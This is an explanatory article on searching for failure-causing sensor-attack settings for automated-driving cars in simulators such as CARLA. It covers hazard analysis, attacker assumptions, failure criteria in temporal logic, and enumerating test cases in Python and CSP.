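# Using parameterised test cases to search for attack settings in simulated autonomous-driving sensors

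## What the method does and what it builds on

A car that brakes or steers for itself depends on its sensors, and an attacker can interfere with what those sensors receive. Testers can study such interference in a driving simulator. They list the possible sensor setups and the ways an attacker could disturb the sensors, and a program runs the simulated drive repeatedly to find the combinations that make the car fail.

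*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A simulated car travels at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who steps out from behind stationary vehicles. Its automatic emergency braking relies on radar alone in this experiment, and an attacker at a fixed point ahead jams the radar to stop it detecting the pedestrian. The researchers repeated the run for a range of jammer distances and signal strengths, kept everything else the same, and recorded "Crash" or "Safe" in a table for each pair of values. As expected, crashes became more likely as the jammer grew stronger or came nearer. The method is meant to find the boundary between "Safe" and "Crash" in the table, which could not have been guessed beforehand.

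### From sensor to brake

A camera only receives light, which it turns into an electrical signal, typically 20 to 60 times a second according to Viktor and Kiss (2026) in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*. The images record colour and texture, but software has to estimate distance because a single camera doesn't measure it directly. Radar and lidar send out energy and measure what comes back, so *Sensor and Sensor Fusion Technology in Autonomous Vehicles* classes them as active sensors and cameras as passive ones.

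Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long. The echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Lidar uses laser light. In the common pulsed design, the sensor times each pulse's return. The distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two because the pulse travels out and back, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface is about 30 metres away. Pulses sent in many directions produce a three-dimensional cloud of points.

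According to *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024), radar has a range of up to 200 metres and works well in rain, fog and darkness, but waves that bounce off the surroundings can make it detect objects that do not exist. Lidar performs much better than radar in clear conditions, but its performance drops in fog, snow and rain. Cameras have trouble in the same weather and when the light changes. Carmakers therefore often combine several kinds of sensor, a practice known as sensor fusion.

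A cloud of points is not yet a pedestrian. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the usual chain of software between sensors and wheels. Perception software, mostly neural networks, takes the sensor data and works out where the car is, where the lanes run and what objects surround it. Planning software predicts how those objects will move and chooses a path and a speed. Control software turns the plan into steering and braking commands. (Some systems replace the whole chain with one network that maps sensor data straight to commands.)

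The emergency-braking car has a shorter chain. Its software collects detections from the sensors in use, and a tracker keeps a list of objects. To avoid braking for something that is not there, the tracker confirms an object only if the sensors detect it at least M times in N sensing periods. The controller then checks the distance and relative speed of the nearest object in front, and warns or brakes if a crash is coming. The jammer acts only at the start of this chain, where it removes detections. The tracker then has nothing to confirm, so the controller, though working correctly, responds as if the road were empty.

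M and N are design choices. A longer observation period filters out more false detections but uses up time, and there is very little time when the radar detects a pedestrian late.

### What a driving simulator computes

Researchers widely use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for this kind of experiment. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts, a server and a client. The server simulates the world: streets, buildings, weather, the position of the sun, other cars that keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights, and pedestrians who mostly stay on the pavement. The client connects the driving software to that world. In each time step *t*, the software receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as camera images and the car's speed, and returns an action *a*ₜ, made up of steering, throttle and brake. The server applies the action to the car, moves everything else,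 and computes the next observation from the car's new position.

Because each action changes what the sensors receive next, this is a *closed loop*. In an open loop, such as when a tester plays recorded camera images to the perception software, the software's decisions don't affect the images that follow. This difference matters greatly for attacks. A car that misses a pedestrian in three frames may detect her in the fourth and still stop. Errors can also compound, as when a small steering error carries the car to a spot where the next image is harder to interpret.

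Unlike a real road, the CARLA simulator also gives the client the exact position and outline of every moving object, along with data on collisions. A program can compare the objects that the perception system reports with the objects that exist, and so distinguish a crash in which the car did not detect a pedestrian from one in which it detected her but braked too weakly.

In 2017 CARLA offered only colour cameras and two "pseudo-sensors" that returned perfect depth and perfect labels for every pixel. CARLA added radar in December 2019, according to its release list. Its current documentation, *Sensors and data*, covers lidar, radar and several kinds of camera. A tester sets attributes such as image resolution, field of view and the time between captures before attaching a sensor to the car. Shimizu and colleagues instead used the engineering tools MATLAB and Simulink, with the Unreal game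 engine, on which CARLA also runs, for the surroundings.

People who simulate attacks usually give cost and danger as their reasons. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that equipping and operating even one robotic car takes considerable money and staff, and that nobody can responsibly stage a child running into the road. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives similar reasons for using the CARLA simulator. For the method described here, repeatability probably matters more than either, because two cells of the crash table are comparable only if the pedestrian steps out at the same moment in both runs. Simulators do not guarantee this by themselves. CARLA, as first published, chose pedestrians' clothes and cars' paint at random, which is enough to change a camera-based detector's output. A tester therefore has to fix the *seed*, the number that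 determines the simulator's random choices. The main limitation listed in *Simulation-based Attack Injection at System-level*, a method description from VALU3S, a European project on testing automated systems, is that the results concern a simulated car.

### Faults and attacks

Engineers simulated sensor failures before they considered attackers, and the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. Matos and colleagues use a standard definition of a *failure* as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service, and a *fault* is its cause. Their example is an ultrasonic parking sensor that reports a wrong distance because a neighbouring sensor interferes with it. If the same sensor misses an object 100 metres away, that is a *limitation* rather than a fault or failure, because the sensor's specified range ends at 2 metres.

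An attack can leave the same trace in the data as a fault. For example, a dead radar and a jammed radar may both return an empty list of objects. But faults occur regardless of the traffic, so a tester can sample them at random and estimate how often they lead to harm, given how often they occur. An attacker picks the moment when the pedestrian is out of sight and the jammer position that works best. The test therefore has to search for the worst case, because the only condition that matters may be one that would almost never arise by accident, and an average over random samples would hide it.

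In *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, Matos injected faults from malfunction and noise into the CARLA simulator while the open-source driving software Autoware drove the car. Tests of sensor faults and sensor attacks need largely the same setup, so most of this one could be reused with attacks in place of faults.

In 2021, Shimizu and colleagues wrote that ISO 26262 covers risks from failures, ISO/PAS 21448 covers risks from the performance limits of systems that work as intended, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of security during development. ISO/PAS 21448 excludes security and ISO/SAE 21434 excludes specific attacks, so neither covered a car made unsafe by radar jamming. To address this gap, they treated an attack as something that pushes a sensor past its performance limits, and measured how strong an attack must be to do this.

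### The terms, applied to the braking car

The pedestrian experiment is a *parameterised test case*, a procedure with named inputs that a program reruns for each set of values. The procedure places the car, starts the pedestrian, switches on the jammer and checks for contact. The jammer's distance and strength are inputs. The braking software is the *system under test*, the software whose behaviour under attack the tester wants to measure. Contact with the pedestrian is the *failure criterion*, the measurable condition for counting a run as failed.

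For each input, the tester writes a *test datatype*, which is a finite list of the values the input may take. In an invented example, jammer distance might be limited to 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. Real distances vary continuously, so the tester is choosing which ones to test and would miss a failure that occurs only at 25 metres.

A *setting* is one complete choice of values for the attack and the *sensor configuration*, which consists of design choices such as the radar's transmit power or the tracker's M and N. The road, the traffic, the weather and the pedestrian's movement belong to the *scenario* in which the tester tries the setting. A *sweep* runs many settings automatically. Trying every combination of the four distances above, five jammer strengths and two tracking rules takes 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 runs in each scenario, and each further input multiplies that total by the number of values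 tried for it.

### Where the idea came from

One line of work behind this method began with the networks inside cars. A modern passenger car typically contains 40 or more electronic control units, which are small computers that control the engine, brakes, doors and other parts and exchange messages over several networks. The usual way to test their security is to hire specialists who try to break in. This is expensive, requires rare skills and mostly happens after the product has been built. *A Formal Model to Facilitate Security Testing in Modern Automotive Systems* (dos Santos, Simpson and Schoop, 2018) proposes complementing this approach with tests derived from a model of the car, which is available to engineers long before the car is built.

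The researchers wrote the model in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a formal language that describes a system as a set of processes exchanging events. They modelled each network as a process, along with the attacker, who could forge commands to a unit, block its communication, eavesdrop on it or change its function. A forged command carried a number from 0 to 10, so the attacker had a finite list of options that a tool could work through. In one example, the researchers joined the attacker to the car's central gateway and allowed three events, which left one possible attack, sending forged command number 2 to the engine control unit.

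The tool for turning such models into executable tests had not yet been built. A CSP model checker would generate the possible sequences of events, and each sequence would become a test case. Attacks on lidar and cameras were also left for future work. The network model assumes an attacker with complete access to the car's wiring, but an attacker can interfere with a sensor from outside, using light or radio waves, and even a perfectly secure network will deliver the false measurement.

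According to the publication list on the University of Oxford's *Eduardo dos Santos* page, the network model goes back to a 2017 workshop, and a paper on sensors followed in June 2018 at a conference on embedded security in cars in Ypsilanti, Michigan. In that paper, *Towards a Simulation-based Framework for the Security Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, dos Santos and Schoop extended an open-source driving simulator with attacks on cameras, which they modelled as computer-graphics effects added to the simulated surroundings. They also presented a CSP model intended to yield systematic tests of all possible combinations of sensor and attack. They described their results as preliminary. Their contribution is probably best described as the aim of having a formal model enumerate the combinations and a simulator try them out.

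Three years later, Shimizu and colleagues wrote that no existing simulator of autonomous systems had built-in models of sensor attacks. The 2018 work seems to contradict this, at least for cameras, though their prototype went further and covered radar, cameras and lidar. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) put the simulation parameters, the scenario and the attack settings into a single configuration file, which the software uses to start the simulators, set up the sensors and activate the attack. A sweep then consists of writing and running many such files.

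### Two questions for a sweep

To find where a given system fails, a tester keeps the sensor configuration fixed and varies the attack. The result is a region of attack settings, such as the jammer distances and strengths at which the car no longer stops in time. If the tester instead wants to know which sensor configuration fails less, they have to run each candidate against the same attacks in the same scenarios.

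After the jamming table, Shimizu and colleagues ran the same attack settings against two tracking rules, one that confirmed an object after two detections in two periods and one that required nine in twelve. The quicker rule led to fewer crashes, but they also noted cases in which the car braked too soon. Counting crashes under attack is therefore not enough to choose between configurations, because a car that brakes at every false detection would do well against a jammer, and its fault would show only in runs without one.

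## Choosing the attacks, parameters and failure criteria

Before the first run, a tester needs a finite list of things to vary and a rule for deciding which runs count as failures. Shimizu and colleagues derived both from a hazard analysis of the emergency-braking car.

### From a hazard to an attack

Their method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), comes from safety engineering. Older methods such as fault tree analysis cover accidents that start with a failed component. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but their interaction causes harm. This suits attacks such as the radar jamming, where the braking software itself has no fault.

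The analyst starts with a diagram of the car's control loop, in which the braking software sends commands to the brakes and receives information from the sensors. The analyst then names the losses to avoid, such as injury or death, and the hazards that could lead to them, before restating each hazard as a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. Shimizu and colleagues defined five. The one they print, SC1, requires that when the nearest object in front is within a defined distance, the car brake within a defined time to slow down and stop.

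The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that could break a constraint. A command can be unsafe in four ways: giving it causes harm, not giving it causes harm, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The researchers found 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to emergency braking. With a jammed radar, the unsafe action is presumably the software giving no brake command while a pedestrian is near.

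To find out why this might happen, the analyst works through a list of hints, such as wrong or missing input and delayed feedback. This step produced 15 hazard scenarios, including one in which a sensor failure stops emergency braking from working.

Shimizu and colleagues added attacks only at the last step. They collected published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar and sorted them into 11 types by the event each one causes. Matching these types to the causes in the hazard scenarios gave 102 attack scenarios. In the jamming example, the sensor failure becomes "the radar fails to detect the pedestrian because of jamming", and the rest of the hazard scenario stays the same.

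Sorting attacks by event keeps the list short, because a new technique with a familiar effect doesn't need a new entry. But the list can't contain an effect that nobody has published. A tester can partly make up for this by starting from the possible effects, whether or not a known attack causes them. A sensor can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or report a real one late or in the wrong place.

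### Which pairs to leave out

An attack scenario contains no numbers until the tester places the jammer in a particular drive and sets its position and strength. Shimizu and colleagues took their drives from the Japanese and European new-car assessment programmes, which have five kinds of scenario with cars and 11 with pedestrians and cyclists, or 278 counting all variations. Pairing each of these with each of the 102 attack scenarios would give 28,356 pairs, a figure they do not calculate. At 40 runs per pair, as in the earlier example, testing every pair would take more than 1.1 million runs.

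Many of these pairs are probably redundant or pointless, but each reason for dropping one needs its own evidence:

- **The sensor data are the same.** Two attack scenarios may both leave the radar with an empty list of objects. One run can stand for both if the tester has compared the altered data. Similar names for the attacks are not enough.
- **The sensor plays no part.** An attack on the camera cannot affect a car that brakes on radar alone. This holds for one sensor configuration, and the pair has to come back when the camera does.
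- **The car crashes anyway.** A *control run*, with the same scenario and sensor configuration but no attack, shows this. The pair then reveals nothing about the attack, but the tester should still report the crash.
- **Nobody could carry out the attack.** This needs evidence about the particular sensor and about every route by which the attack could cause harm.

A tester who drops a scenario because one attack is difficult may miss another way to cause the same failure. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes two ways a false lidar object might make a car brake hard. An object less than 5 metres away would do it directly, but attackers have difficulty producing one against modern sensors and robust detectors. The second way uses a false object that is farther away and moves over several frames. The tracker accepts it, the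 prediction software extends its path into the car's, and the planner brakes.

The list of omitted pairs is worth publishing with the results, because without it a reader can't tell a pair that passed from one that nobody ran.

### What the assumed attacker can do

The strength of a simulated jammer has no natural upper limit. If a program can raise it indefinitely, the jammer will eventually blind any radar, and the resulting crash reveals little about the car. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with simulated road users who try to hit the car, because no driving software can avoid them if they are powerful enough. The paper suggests adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a collision.

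Distance causes a similar problem. Suppose a car crashes whenever the jammer is within 20 metres. A tester who tries 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres finds crashes in half the runs. One who continues in the same steps to 100 metres finds them in a fifth, and one who starts at 30 metres finds none and may call the car safe. The car is the same each time, so the crash rates differ only because the testers chose different distances. The 20-metre boundary is a property of the simulated car, but it matters only if an attacker could get that close. Testers therefore have to state what attacker they assume and use that to set both ends of a range.

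*Position* has the clearest limits. A roadside jammer cannot be in the car's lane, and its distance from the car shrinks as the car approaches, so the input has to be the initial distance. A jammer in a vehicle ahead could stay at a constant distance. The two attackers have different parameters, and one list of distances cannot represent both.

The attacker's *access* determines which data the attack may change. Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2022, *Technical Report*) analysed threats to Apollo, an open-source driving system. They distinguish outsiders, who come in through public interfaces such as sensors, from insiders, who alter messages between software components. An insider could write any object at any position into a message, so the range of allowed values is much wider than for an outsider, who can produce only what the sensor is able to report.

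The attacker's *knowledge* affects the timing and accuracy of an attack. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses only two parameters, the delay's length and start time, to describe an attack that slows perception. The attacker in that study knows the perception software completely and chooses the start time. If the attacker cannot tell when a pedestrian will step out, the tester should spread the start times across the run and report how often the car fails, because reporting only the worst start time would assume knowledge the attacker doesn't have.

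The survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a way to express such limits. They rate an attack's *precision* (how well the attacker controls the error) and *continuity* (how many frames it affects) as low, medium or high. Precision is at most medium if real-world conditions outside the attacker's control reduce accuracy, and continuity is at most medium if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. In a sweep, the tester could measure precision as the scatter in a false object's position and continuity as the share of frames affected, but would still have to choose the numerical limits.

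Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, score the feasibility of published camera attacks with a points system from the security standard ISO/SAE 21434. More points mean a less feasible attack. An attack gets 11 points if it needs full knowledge of the system, 5 if it needs partial knowledge and 0 if it needs none, plus points for the expertise, equipment and closeness to the car it requires. For example, an attack that needs a proficient attacker (3), specialised equipment (4), a distance under 10 metres (1) and partial knowledge (5) scores 13, which counts as highly feasible. If the same attack needs full knowledge, it scores 19 and its feasibility is medium.

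Such scores can justify testing one attack before another, but they are a poor source for parameter ranges. The score uses the distance at which the original researchers evaluated the attack. The attack could well work from farther away, so a tester shouldn't use that distance as an upper limit.

How much the attacker is assumed to know about the system probably matters more for some sensors than others. According to *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), attacks on cameras mostly involve changes to the physical surroundings, while attacks on lidar and radar interfere with the sensor itself and tend to assume full knowledge of the system.

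### Tests from threat models

The car industry already derives security tests from lists of threats, mostly for networks and control units. The process usually starts with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). In the worked example in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the analysts start with possible damage, identify the threats that could cause it, and then trace attack paths from the Bluetooth interface through a chain of control units. They rate each for feasibility and impact to obtain a risk.

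Marksteiner and Priller (2021), in *A Model-Driven Methodology for Automotive Cybersecurity Test Case Generation*, turn such paths into tests. Every step in a path has a cost to the attacker, and the tester sets the minimum total cost at which the system counts as secure enough. All lower-cost paths become test cases, starting with the lowest, and the system passes if none of the attacks succeeds. In their example the minimum is 30, and the lowest-cost paths through three possible versions of a system cost 23, 30 and 28, so the first and third versions need work. This gives a clear rule for which attacks to leave out, but the rule depends on the accuracy of the cost estimates.

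Dantas and colleagues kept every attack path to be sure of complete coverage. They also began with STPA, found 4 hazards and 21 loss scenarios (their equivalent of hazard scenarios), and had a program list every path by which an attacker could cause them. It found 246 paths, 152 for outsiders and 94 for insiders, in under two seconds. Keeping them all is practical when the output is a list, but would be much less so if each path needed a set of simulations.

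More recent work automates other steps. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and Yang (2025) use language models to build attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. In four industry projects, their system identified 11 critical attack paths that penetration testing then confirmed. *STAF* (2025) uses language models for the next step, writing executable tests from attack trees. In *Formal Methods-Based Security Testing Utilizing Threat Modeling, Automata Learning, and Model Checking*, Marksteiner (2025) also derives tests from threat models, but for communication protocols.

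These methods could help a tester decide which attacks to include in a sweep and justify leaving others out, but they are less help in choosing parameter values. A path through a network is a series of steps that either works or doesn't, whereas jamming varies in strength, distance and timing. The threat analysis closest to perception, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), also leaves parameter values open. It combines safety and security analysis for camera-based neural networks. One of its threats is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner rate the threat's impact high, its feasibility medium and its risk high, and recommend countermeasures. A tester would still have to choose the sticker's size, position and distance from the camera.

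### When a run counts as failed

A tester can apply a failure criterion at several points between the sensor and the crash.

| Criterion | The run fails when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | a visible object goes unreported for too long | the car may still stop in time |
| False detection | the software reports an object that does not exist | the object may be outside the car's path |
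| Position error | the reported position is too far off for too long | the error that matters depends on speed and distance |
| Time or distance limit | the car brakes too late after an object comes close | the result depends on the limits chosen |
| Crash | the car touches an object | near misses count as passes |

Failure criteria applied early in the processing chain show which part went wrong, but they also count errors that do no harm. In one of Shimizu and colleagues' runs, the jammed radar detected the pedestrian far too late, yet the car stopped safely because the camera had detected her. This run is a failure if the criterion is missed detection by the radar, but not if the criterion is a crash. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the system under test is the radar's perception or the whole car.

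Tuncali and colleagues require a sensor to detect an object within a set time only while the object is physically visible to it. For a jammed radar, "visible" has to mean that the radar has an unobstructed line of sight to the pedestrian. If it meant that the radar could detect her, the requirement would not apply whenever jamming hid her, so the radar could never fail it.

Two of their other requirements cover problems that a simple count of crashes would miss. One flags any run in which a collision closely follows a period of poor detection. They note that this suggests a connection but does not prove that the sensor error caused the crash, and comparison with a control run is stronger evidence. The other catches needless braking by limiting how long the car may use more than half its braking force when no collision is predicted.

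One recording of a run is enough to calculate all of these, so there is little reason to record only crashes. Shimizu and colleagues built a check for SC1 that calculates the correct braking command from the measured positions and speeds, calculates it again from the true ones, and compares the results. In their published examples, they instead stopped the simulation at a crash for brevity.

### Measuring the margin

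"Brake in time" is too vague for a program to check. Tuncali and colleagues write their requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on values that change over time. Its two most useful operators here are □, "at every moment", and ◇ with a time interval, "at some moment in this interval". The braking part of SC1 could be written as

□( *d* ≤ *D* → ◇[0, *τ*] *b* ≥ *B* )

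Here *d* is the distance to the nearest object in front and *b* is the car's braking, measured as deceleration. The tester sets the distance *D*, the time *τ* and the minimum braking *B*. Whenever an object is within *D*, the car must brake with at least *B* at some moment in the next *τ* seconds. *d* has to be the true distance from the simulator. If it came from the jammed radar, no object would ever appear to be within *D*, and the car would pass the test without braking.

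A formula like this can give more than pass or fail. Its *robustness value* is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't, and its size shows by how much. The calculation follows a few rules. A comparison scores its distance from the threshold, so *b* ≥ *B* scores *b* − *B*. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger score and "and" the smaller. □ takes the lowest score over the run, and ◇ takes the highest in its interval. Since "if p then q" means "not p, or q", the value for the braking formula is

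*r* = min over *t* of max( *d*(*t*) − *D*, max over [*t*, *t* + *τ*] of *b* − *B* )

In an invented example, a car approaches a pedestrian in plain view at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second. *D* is 12 metres, *τ* is 0.5 seconds, *B* is 4 m/s² and the car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. If it starts braking 0.3 seconds after coming within 12 metres, it has 0.2 seconds to spare, or 1.4 metres at that speed, so *r* is +1.4. If jamming delays the braking to 0.8 seconds, the car is 0.3 seconds late and *r* is −2.1.

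If the car never brakes, *r* is −4, because it then measures the missing braking instead of the distance. A car that brakes 0.6 seconds late also gets −4, so *r* doesn't distinguish the two cases. Because the calculation compares metres with metres per second squared, a tester should first put both on a common scale. The scale changes the size of *r* but not its sign.

A negative value does not necessarily mean a crash. The car that braked 0.3 seconds late was 6.4 metres from the pedestrian and needed 3 metres to stop, so it stopped 3.4 metres short of her. With *D* at 6.5 metres, a car that used the full half second would stop just as it reached her, and braking any later would cause a crash. At 50 km/h the same calculation gives 19 metres, so a single value of *D* cannot mark the crash threshold in scenarios with different speeds.

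## Writing sensor configurations and attacks as enumerated datatypes

The attack scenarios of Shimizu and colleagues still lack the values that a simulator needs. The tester supplies these values by writing test datatypes, and how the types are combined determines the number of tests.

### Products and sums

A *product type* has several fields, and each of its values contains one value for every field. If a camera has two exposure modes and two resolutions, its configuration is a product with 2 × 2 = 4 values. A *sum type* is a choice between alternatives, each with its own fields, and its number of values is the total across the alternatives.

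*Types*, the University of Oxford's manual page for the model-checking tool FDR, gives an example of a colour type that uses both. A colour is a mixture of red, green and blue, or a shade of grey, or black, or white. The three components and the grey shade are numbers from 0 to 15, so the type has 16 × 16 × 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 4,114 values.

A sum type suits attacks because their parameters differ. Glare has a brightness and a bearing (the direction the light comes from), whereas a partly covered lens has only a degree of coverage. "No attack" can be an alternative with no fields, so the list of test cases includes the control runs.

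### Counting the settings of a small car

A hypothetical car has one camera and one radar. The camera has two exposure modes and two resolutions. It is subject to either no attack, glare at one of five brightness levels from one of three bearings, or lens occlusion at one of four levels. That makes 1 + 5 × 3 + 4 = 20 attack values and 2 × 2 × 20 = 80 camera settings.

The radar has three transmit powers and two tracking rules, and the attack on it is either none or jamming at one of five strengths from one of six distances. That makes 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 attack values and 6 × 31 = 186 radar settings. In Python, the types and the loop could look like this:

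```python
from collections import namedtuple

NoAttack  = namedtuple("NoAttack", "")
Glare     = namedtuple("Glare", "brightness bearing_deg")
Occlusion = namedtuple("Occlusion", "level")
Jamming   = namedtuple("Jamming", "strength_db distance_m")

camera_attacks = (
    [NoAttack()]
    + [Glare(b, d) for b in (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) for d in (-30, 0, 30)]
    + [Occlusion(n) for n in (1, 2, 3, 4)]
)
radar_attacks = (
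    [NoAttack()]
    + [Jamming(s, d) for s in (0, 10, 20, 30, 40)
                     for d in (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60)]
)

cameras = [(exposure, resolution, attack)
           for exposure in ("automatic", "fixed")
           for resolution in ("low", "high")
           for attack in camera_attacks]
radars = [(power, tracking, attack)
          for power in ("low", "medium", "high")
          for tracking in ("2 of 2", "9 of 12")
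          for attack in radar_attacks]

assert len(cameras) == 80 and len(radars) == 186

for camera in cameras:
    for radar in radars:
        result = run_scenario(camera, radar, seed=1)
        save(camera, radar, result)
```

Each plus sign joins the alternatives of a sum type, and each extra "for" combines the existing values with every value of another field in a product type. The "assert" line stops the program if someone has changed the length of a list by mistake.

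The tester still has to write `run_scenario`, which sets up the simulator, drives the car and applies the failure criterion. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the simulator's collision detector registers an event each time the car hits something. If the criterion is contact with the pedestrian, the function therefore has to check what the car hit and combine several events into one result.

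The number of settings depends on which combinations the tester wants:

| Contents of the list | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor at a time, the other fixed and not attacked | 80 + 186 | 266 |
| At most one attack, with every pair of configurations | 24 × (1 + 19 + 30) | 1,200 |
| Both sensors together | 80 × 186 | 14,880 |
| A flat table of all nine fields | 2 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 | 43,200 |

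The 266 settings include one duplicate, the control run in which both sensors have their fixed configuration. They also omit some pairs of configurations, which could matter because glare might be dangerous only when the radar transmits at low power. Trying each attack with all 4 × 6 = 24 pairs includes the missing ones and takes 1,200 runs.

The other 13,680 of the 14,880 settings attack both sensors at once. Listing them all assumes that the attacker can choose the two attacks independently. If both come from one place at the roadside, that place fixes both the bearing of the glare and the distance of the jammer, so many of the listed pairs are impossible.

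A tester who gives each field its own spreadsheet column gets the flat table. It is nearly three times as long as the list of 14,880 settings but contains none of them, because each row describes all three attacks at once, with a glare brightness, an occlusion level and a jamming strength. The table also has no control runs.

Adding a column for the type of attack on each sensor would fix this, but it would multiply the number of rows by 3 × 2, to 259,200. Many rows would contain meaningless values, such as a glare brightness when there is no glare. Running the whole table would repeat each control run 1,800 times, once for every combination of the unused values.

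### The same types in CSP

The formal language CSP has its own notation for such choices. An *event* is a single step that cannot be interrupted. A *channel* is a name that becomes an event once it has a value for each of its fields, and the values come from sets that the modeller usually keeps finite. dos Santos and colleagues used channels to list what an attacker on a vehicle's internal networks can do. In the plain-text form of CSP, their process is:

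```
Attacker = spoofing?b:All_Buses?c:{0..10} -> Attacker
        [] block?b:All_Buses -> Attacker
        [] eavesdrop?b:All_Buses -> Attacker
        [] change_functionality?b:All_Buses -> Attacker
```

The question mark means that the process accepts any value from the set after it, and the arrow comes before what happens next. The square brackets mean *external choice*, in which the process offers several events and its surroundings determine which one occurs. `All_Buses` is the set of units that the attacker can reach, such as the engine control unit.

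For each unit, the attacker can choose from 11 forged commands and three other actions, or 14 events. With ten units, the attacker has 140 options at every step. Because the process starts again after each event, there are 19,600 two-step attacks and over 2.7 million three-step attacks.

The researchers narrowed this down with *parallel composition*, which runs two processes side by side and requires them to perform shared events together. In their gateway example, `Attacker` and the gateway have the same three events: `gateway_canhs1`, `engine_cu` and the forged command `spoofing.engine_cu.2`.

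Under CSP's usual rule, both processes would have to take part in all three events. But `Attacker`, as published, never performs `gateway_canhs1` or `engine_cu`, so neither could occur. The two processes probably need different event sets. This kind of mistake is easy to miss in a test generator, because if a restriction is so strict that it leaves no tests, the sweep has no failures. The tester should check that at least one complete attack remains.

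The next model illustrates the notation using the invented car. It does not reproduce the sensor model that dos Santos and Schoop presented in 2018.

```
datatype CameraAttack = CameraClear | Glare.{1..5}.{1..3} | Occlusion.{1..4}
datatype RadarAttack  = RadarClear | Jamming.{1..5}.{1..6}

channel camera : {1..2}.{1..2}.CameraAttack
channel radar  : {1..3}.{1..2}.RadarAttack

OneSensor   = camera?e?r?a -> STOP [] radar?p?t?a -> STOP
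BothSensors = camera?e?r?a -> radar?p?t?b -> STOP
```

A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can perform, and a complete trace is one that runs to the end. `OneSensor` has 266 complete traces because choosing between the two channels adds their numbers of values, and `BothSensors` has 14,880 because using one channel after the other multiplies them. If the tester runs `BothSensors` in parallel with a process that accepts radar events only when there is no jamming, 80 × 6 = 480 complete traces remain.

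Type checking also catches some mistakes before the first run. In newer versions of FDR, an event that lacks a field has a different type from a complete event, according to the University of Oxford's *Type System*. A glare attack with no bearing would therefore cause an error. But the jammer's strength and distance are both integers, so the type checker would accept them in the wrong order.

### Getting tests out of a model checker

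The Python loop lists the 14,880 combinations, so a model checker is not needed for that. CSP is more useful when the order of events matters, for instance when jamming works only if it begins before the tracker has confirmed the pedestrian.

FDR checks *refinement*, which in its simplest form means that every trace of one process is also a trace of another. If the check fails, FDR returns a counterexample, a trace of the first process that the second doesn't have. To get a test, the tester asserts that no attack can succeed and has FDR look for a counterexample. Any counterexample is an attack that succeeds in the model, and its steps can be tried on the real system. dos Santos and colleagues planned a tool that would use FDR's traces this way, and other researchers later built such tools for a different part of the car, the system that receives software updates by radio.

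Mahmood, Fouillade and colleagues (2020), in *A Model-Based Security Testing Approach for Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*, translated attack trees into CSP. Alternatives in the tree become an external choice, steps with a fixed order become a sequence, and steps that can come in any order become processes that run independently. The ordering affects the number of tests, since five steps in a fixed order give one trace, but five steps in any order give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

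Their tool adds an event called `attackSucceed` to the end of every attack. The model of normal behaviour doesn't contain this event, so any trace that reaches it is a counterexample. The tool saves the trace as a test, adds it to the permitted behaviour so that FDR won't return it again, and repeats the check until FDR finds nothing new. It then runs the tests automatically. In the demonstration, the tree had one branch for adding a malicious software image to the update servers and another for modifying an existing image. Both attacks succeeded. The researchers had assumed an attacker with full access to the servers and their signing keys, so the demonstration is better evidence of how well the tool works than of how secure the update system is.

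*A formal framework for security testing of automotive over-the-air update systems* (Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar loop but adds a detailed model of the update system, Uptane. To simulate an attack, the researchers replaced the network process with one that blocks, reads or changes messages. Their tool produced 23 tests, 18 of them for eavesdropping, while an earlier version without the loop had produced three. They translated the tests by hand into attacks on a test bench with two small computers in place of control units.

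Kirk and colleagues kept their model small by limiting it to a single update cycle, because the time needed to generate tests grew exponentially with more cycles. They also reduced version numbers and expiry times to the values 1, 2 and 3, for past, present and future. Three values are enough because the update system only checks whether one time is later than another. A jammer's strength is harder to reduce to three values, because the tester wants to know how strong it must be for the attack to succeed.

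Their loop needs a new check for each test. It would need 14,881 checks for the invented car's 14,880 traces, because the last check finds nothing. This is another reason to use an ordinary program for plain combinations.

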